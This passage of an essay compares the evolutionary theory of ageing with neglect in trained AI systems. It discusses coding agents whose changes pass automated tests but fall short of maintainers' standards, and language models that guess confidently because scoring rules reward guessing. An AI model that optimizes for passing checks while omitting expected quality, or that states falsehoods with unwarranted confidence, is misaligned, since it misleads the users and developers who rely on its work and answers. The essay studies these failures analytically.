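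The loss of the elephant's teeth could belong under either heading. Lemaître and colleagues count growing body parts that wear out, such as teeth, as part of the maintenance that the disposable soma theory covers. But they also cite the lack of tooth replacement in old elephants as a possible example of the rival developmental theory. They call this hypofunction, meaning that a useful process stops or runs too weakly. The two explanations differ over whether growing more teeth would take resources from reproduction, and the starvation of old elephants doesn't settle that. Lemaître and colleagues also show that the developmental theory can work through mutation accumulation, in which case the missing teeth would be closer to omission.

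### The lesson without a goal

Phrases such as "evolution not caring" treat natural selection as if it had a goal. In *Ageing and the Goal of Evolution*, the philosopher Justin Garson argues that this metaphor distorts the biology of ageing. He traces it from Weismann through Medawar to a 2002 review. Medawar wrote that what parasites do after reproducing is "not on the agenda of evolution", and the review called ageing a product of "evolutionary neglect". Kirkwood's label, "disposable soma", also alludes to cheap electronics that people throw away instead of repairing.

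Garson objects that the metaphor makes weak selection at late ages seem to mean that old people are useless. Old people can affect how many descendants their relatives leave. According to the grandmother hypothesis, menopause evolved because it led women to switch from having children to helping with grandchildren. Studies using data from Quebec and Finland found higher fitness among mothers whose own mothers helped raise the children. Garson prefers the standard explanation that selection weakens because few people lived to be old, and mentions Wensink and colleagues' challenge to it only in a footnote.

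If a grandmother's health helps her grandchildren survive, then health after menopause contributes to fitness, and evolution seems to have given its maintenance too little weight rather than none. Yudkowsky's claim that an old elephant's death makes no difference to its own reproduction leaves out any help it might give to relatives. The narrower point about suffering still holds, because even a helpful grandmother would gain no descendants by dying painlessly.

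Garson doesn't object to every metaphor, and most writers who use this one know its limits. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) say in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that comparing evolution to an engineer is useful because of where the comparison fails. Yudkowsky compares selection to water flowing downhill. Garson uses a similar example, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any starting point without having a goal.

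Both claims about neglect hold without the metaphor. Variants that leave more copies become more common. If a trait makes no difference to the number of copies, selection doesn't preserve it. If a trait adds copies but uses resources that would add more elsewhere, variants that put less into it will spread. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof also requires only a process that keeps reaching states with higher scores, not a robot that wants anything.

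But natural selection often doesn't optimize as thoroughly as their model requires. *An Alien God* gives the example of the human retina, which has its light-sensitive cells at the back because no single mutation could reverse the structure. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that humans may still have an appendix because a smaller one is more prone to dangerous infection, so selection can't remove it gradually. A defect in the body may therefore persist only because selection never produced a fix, however much that fix would have improved fitness.

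In machine learning the objective is literal, because developers write it down as a formula, but the trained system doesn't necessarily pursue it. Maier and colleagues point out that finite data, limited models and imperfect search all leave a gap between the objective and what training produces, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict what a trained system will neglect.

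## Whether the analogy holds for trained AI systems

Kirkwood's explanation of ageing would apply to an AI system under three conditions. A scarce resource has to serve several purposes, as energy does in an animal. The trait that people want has to use some of that resource. And the objective has to reward the trait, but less than people would. If the objective doesn't reward the trait at all, the trait is neglected because the objective omits it, which Kirkwood's explanation doesn't cover.

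Developers often meet the third condition, because they score what they can measure. The first two are harder to establish. The scarce resource might be network capacity, since a neural network has a fixed number of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five input features into two dimensions and then reproduce them, with errors on some features counting more than errors on others. When all five features were always active, the network kept the two that counted most and dropped the other three, although reproducing those would also have improved its score. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented all five, with some interference between them. Limited capacity can therefore produce an allocation trade-off, but it is far from clear that it explains untidy code or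 false confidence in models billions of times larger.

Training compute, the processing power used to train a model, is scarce, but developers, rather than the training algorithm, decide how to divide it among skills. Output length is a better analogue for an organism's limited energy, at least for a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own. Writing documentation takes time and text that the agent could have used on the fix itself, and developers may limit both.

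Researchers can test for underinvestment by increasing a system's budget without changing its objective and checking whether the neglected trait recovers. A larger budget would not help if the neglect had another cause.

### How training differs from selection

A trained model has no body to maintain, and its weights don't wear out or change with use. They can also be copied exactly, so the copying errors that Kirkwood started from don't arise. Companies do retire models, usually because they have a better one, and one could call that extrinsic mortality. But a short expected life matters in Kirkwood's theory because it makes repair less worthwhile, and a model's weights don't need repair.

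Nothing in AI development matches the split between soma and germ line. Developers can reuse training code and data for the next generation of models, but they can also start a new model from an old one's weights or train it on an old one's outputs, so the weights are not necessarily disposable like a soma.

The most important practical difference is that developers can revise the objective, but they may notice a neglected trait late or fail to find a good measure of what they want.

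Some writers doubt that evolution is any guide to AI. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution selects for particular traits, which change with circumstances, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. Factory soot made dark colouring an advantage for England's peppered moths, and cleaner air later reversed this. Someone who trains an image classifier rewards the same thing throughout, so the classifier should be more likely to keep doing what training rewarded. A reply under the essay points out that the traits rewarded in training can change too. A tactic might help the Go program AlphaGo early on, then stop helping once its opponents learn to counter it. The essayist answers that winning was rewarded all along. But by the same reasoning, evolution rewarded moths for leaving descendants all along, and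 colour was a tactic for doing so. The essayist does accept the weaker claim that the same behaviour can have very different consequences once circumstances change. Chatbots also fit the essay's contrast less well than classifiers do, because developers typically train them first to predict text and then for other goals.

Other critics say that direct evidence has superseded the analogy. Evolution was a reasonable source of guesses about AI in 2005, they argue, but researchers can now train a system and watch how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. They add that evolution shapes a genome, which builds a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training shapes the finished network directly, so evolution's failure to give humans one particular goal is weak evidence that training will fail in the same way. Defenders reply that their argument doesn't depend on evolution, which is only one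 illustration of it. A high score doesn't show how a system achieved it, they say, so it isn't enough to predict what the system will do elsewhere. That seems right, but only experiments on trained systems can show how often training goes wrong and how badly.

### Code that passes its tests

Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Automated tests are a convenient way to score the attempts because they run quickly and need no human judge. They generally don't check whether the code is readable, well documented or easy to change later.

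The evaluation group METR measured what such tests miss in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and its work passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the submissions closely and found that none could be added to the project as submitted, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, compared with about 1.3 hours to do a typical task from the start.

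If correctness and tidiness had competed for limited effort, the agent might have written worse documentation when it got the main function right. METR found no major difference, but only four submissions passed, too few to show much. The projects were also mature and had unusually high standards.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Across the five models, the success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

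The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. If a few sentences of instruction are enough, the agent already had the ability and room to do better, which suggests it left out work it could have done. This kind of neglect can also shrink from one model to the next. METR describes the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet as mostly an improvement in code quality.

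*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that scores the wider qualities directly. A submission gets zero if it has any fault for which a maintainer would reject it. One task was to print all of a program's warnings through a single helper function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines without it. The program behaves the same either way, so an ordinary test would pass both versions. But if someone later changed where the helper sends its output, the remaining lines would still go to the old destination, and a test of the program's current behavior gives no credit for preventing that.

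The tasks in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, are larger and put more weight on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place, for example, the agent should also fix the same bug elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are weighted quality scores, so they don't mean maintainers would merge 49% of the work.

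Cognition reports each model's score at its best level of reasoning effort, so more reasoning has not closed the gap. This is some evidence that a shortage of output isn't the cause. But a low score needn't mean neglect. Cognition finds that models struggle to infer what users want, and a model can't supply a quality it fails to recognize. It is also hard to know what the newest models' training rewarded, since developers may now score code quality as well as test results. METR's results seem to show mostly omission, whereas the FrontierCode scores reflect both neglect and inability.

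### When replacing code beats maintaining it

Untidy code matters more the longer it has to last. In *Disposable Implementations*, Treude (2026) asks when coding agents should rewrite a program from scratch instead of maintaining it. Each rewrite would replace the code but keep the requirements, tests and records. Treude doesn't compare this to biology, but the arrangement looks a good deal like a germ line and a soma. The trade-off is similar too, because upkeep is worth less when replacement is easy.

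Coding agents reduce the work of writing the replacement, but not necessarily the work of checking it, moving data across, or fitting it to other systems that depend on it. Old code can also hold knowledge that nobody recorded. Treude imagines a service with a safeguard that engineers added after a failure but never documented or tested. Agents rebuild the service from its records and leave out the safeguard, and the new version still passes its tests.

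In one experiment that Treude cites, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times, and each version passed all 37 checks. The records it worked from came to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module, and they need maintenance too. Maintaining code can also reduce later work. In an informal test, reorganizing a 17,000-line file meant that an agent had to read 83% less text to make the same later change. Treude concludes that the published examples don't show that repeated replacement is safe or economical.

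Kirkwood's reasoning applies better to maintaining a project's code than to training itself. Maintenance uses scarce money and working time, and maintaining code beyond its useful life wastes them. But the people running the project decide how much maintenance to do, and they will underinvest if they leave out costs that fall on others, such as the users of a service that loses its safeguard.

### Networks that stop learning

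Neural networks can lose the ability to learn when they train on one task after another, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks on a long series of tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the level of a simple linear model, even though the later tasks were no harder. As training went on, more of the network's units stopped responding to any input, its weights grew, and its internal representations became less varied.

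Weights can deteriorate, though from further training rather than from use. Dohare and colleagues prevented this by continually resetting a very small share of the least useful units to new random values. This is a kind of somatic maintenance, but it takes very little from anything else because the replaced units contribute little to the current task.

This is a case of omission, because while the network trains on one pair of objects, its objective counts only its errors on that pair and does not reward the ability to learn the next. It resembles mutation accumulation more than the disposable soma. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Clare Lyle and colleagues found several independent causes of this loss of learning ability, and fixing only one was not always enough. Combining two standard techniques, one that rescales the signals inside the network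 and one that keeps its weights small, worked well across a range of artificial tasks.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Jacob Springer and colleagues, reports a related problem in language models. They compared versions of a small model trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). After further training to follow instructions, the version with more initial training did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. Longer initial training had improved the model at its original task but made it more sensitive to later changes. The closest biological parallel is the developmental theory of ageing, in which a process that helps early in life does harm later because it continues. No shared budget is involved, and the first stage's training objective doesn't account for how well the second stage will go.

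Developers can often avoid both problems by freezing a model's weights at release and training a successor. These problems would matter more for a system that had to keep learning for years.

### Guessing instead of admitting uncertainty

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explain why language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting that they don't know. Some errors begin in the first stage of training, because text contains no pattern from which a model could work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage.

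Later training could teach the model to abstain, but common scoring rules discourage this. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining does. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

In its 2025 post about the paper, OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost zero, one or three points.

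| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | One-point penalty | Three-point penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model that guesses nearly every time scores slightly higher, although it is wrong almost three times as often. With either penalty, it scores far lower than the other model, and a model that refused to answer anything would outscore both.

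The no-penalty rule is a case of omission, because it gives no points for admitting ignorance. The elephant's painful death was also a case of omission, but no gene gained from the pain, whereas here a lucky guess gains a point. There is also no equivalent of Kirkwood's shared budget, since "I don't know" takes less text than most answers and needs hardly any capacity. Mehul Damani and colleagues support this reading in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They trained models to state their confidence along with each answer, and rewarded them for being right and for stating a confidence that matched how often they were right. The models' confidence became much more accurate, and their answers were no less accurate than those of models trained with the ordinary reward.

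Benchmarks have begun to change as well. In November 2025 the firm Artificial Analysis published AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on which wrong answers lose points and abstentions don't. A model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right. Only three models in the initial comparison scored above zero, and the best reached 4.8 out of 100.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can tell how sure it needs to be. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). If the penalty is too small, training would underinvest in avoiding wrong answers rather than neglect it entirely. For example, if a wrong answer does a user three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user would want an answer only when the model is at least 75% sure. With a penalty of one point,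 the best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a model trained on that score would sometimes abstain, but less often than the user would want.
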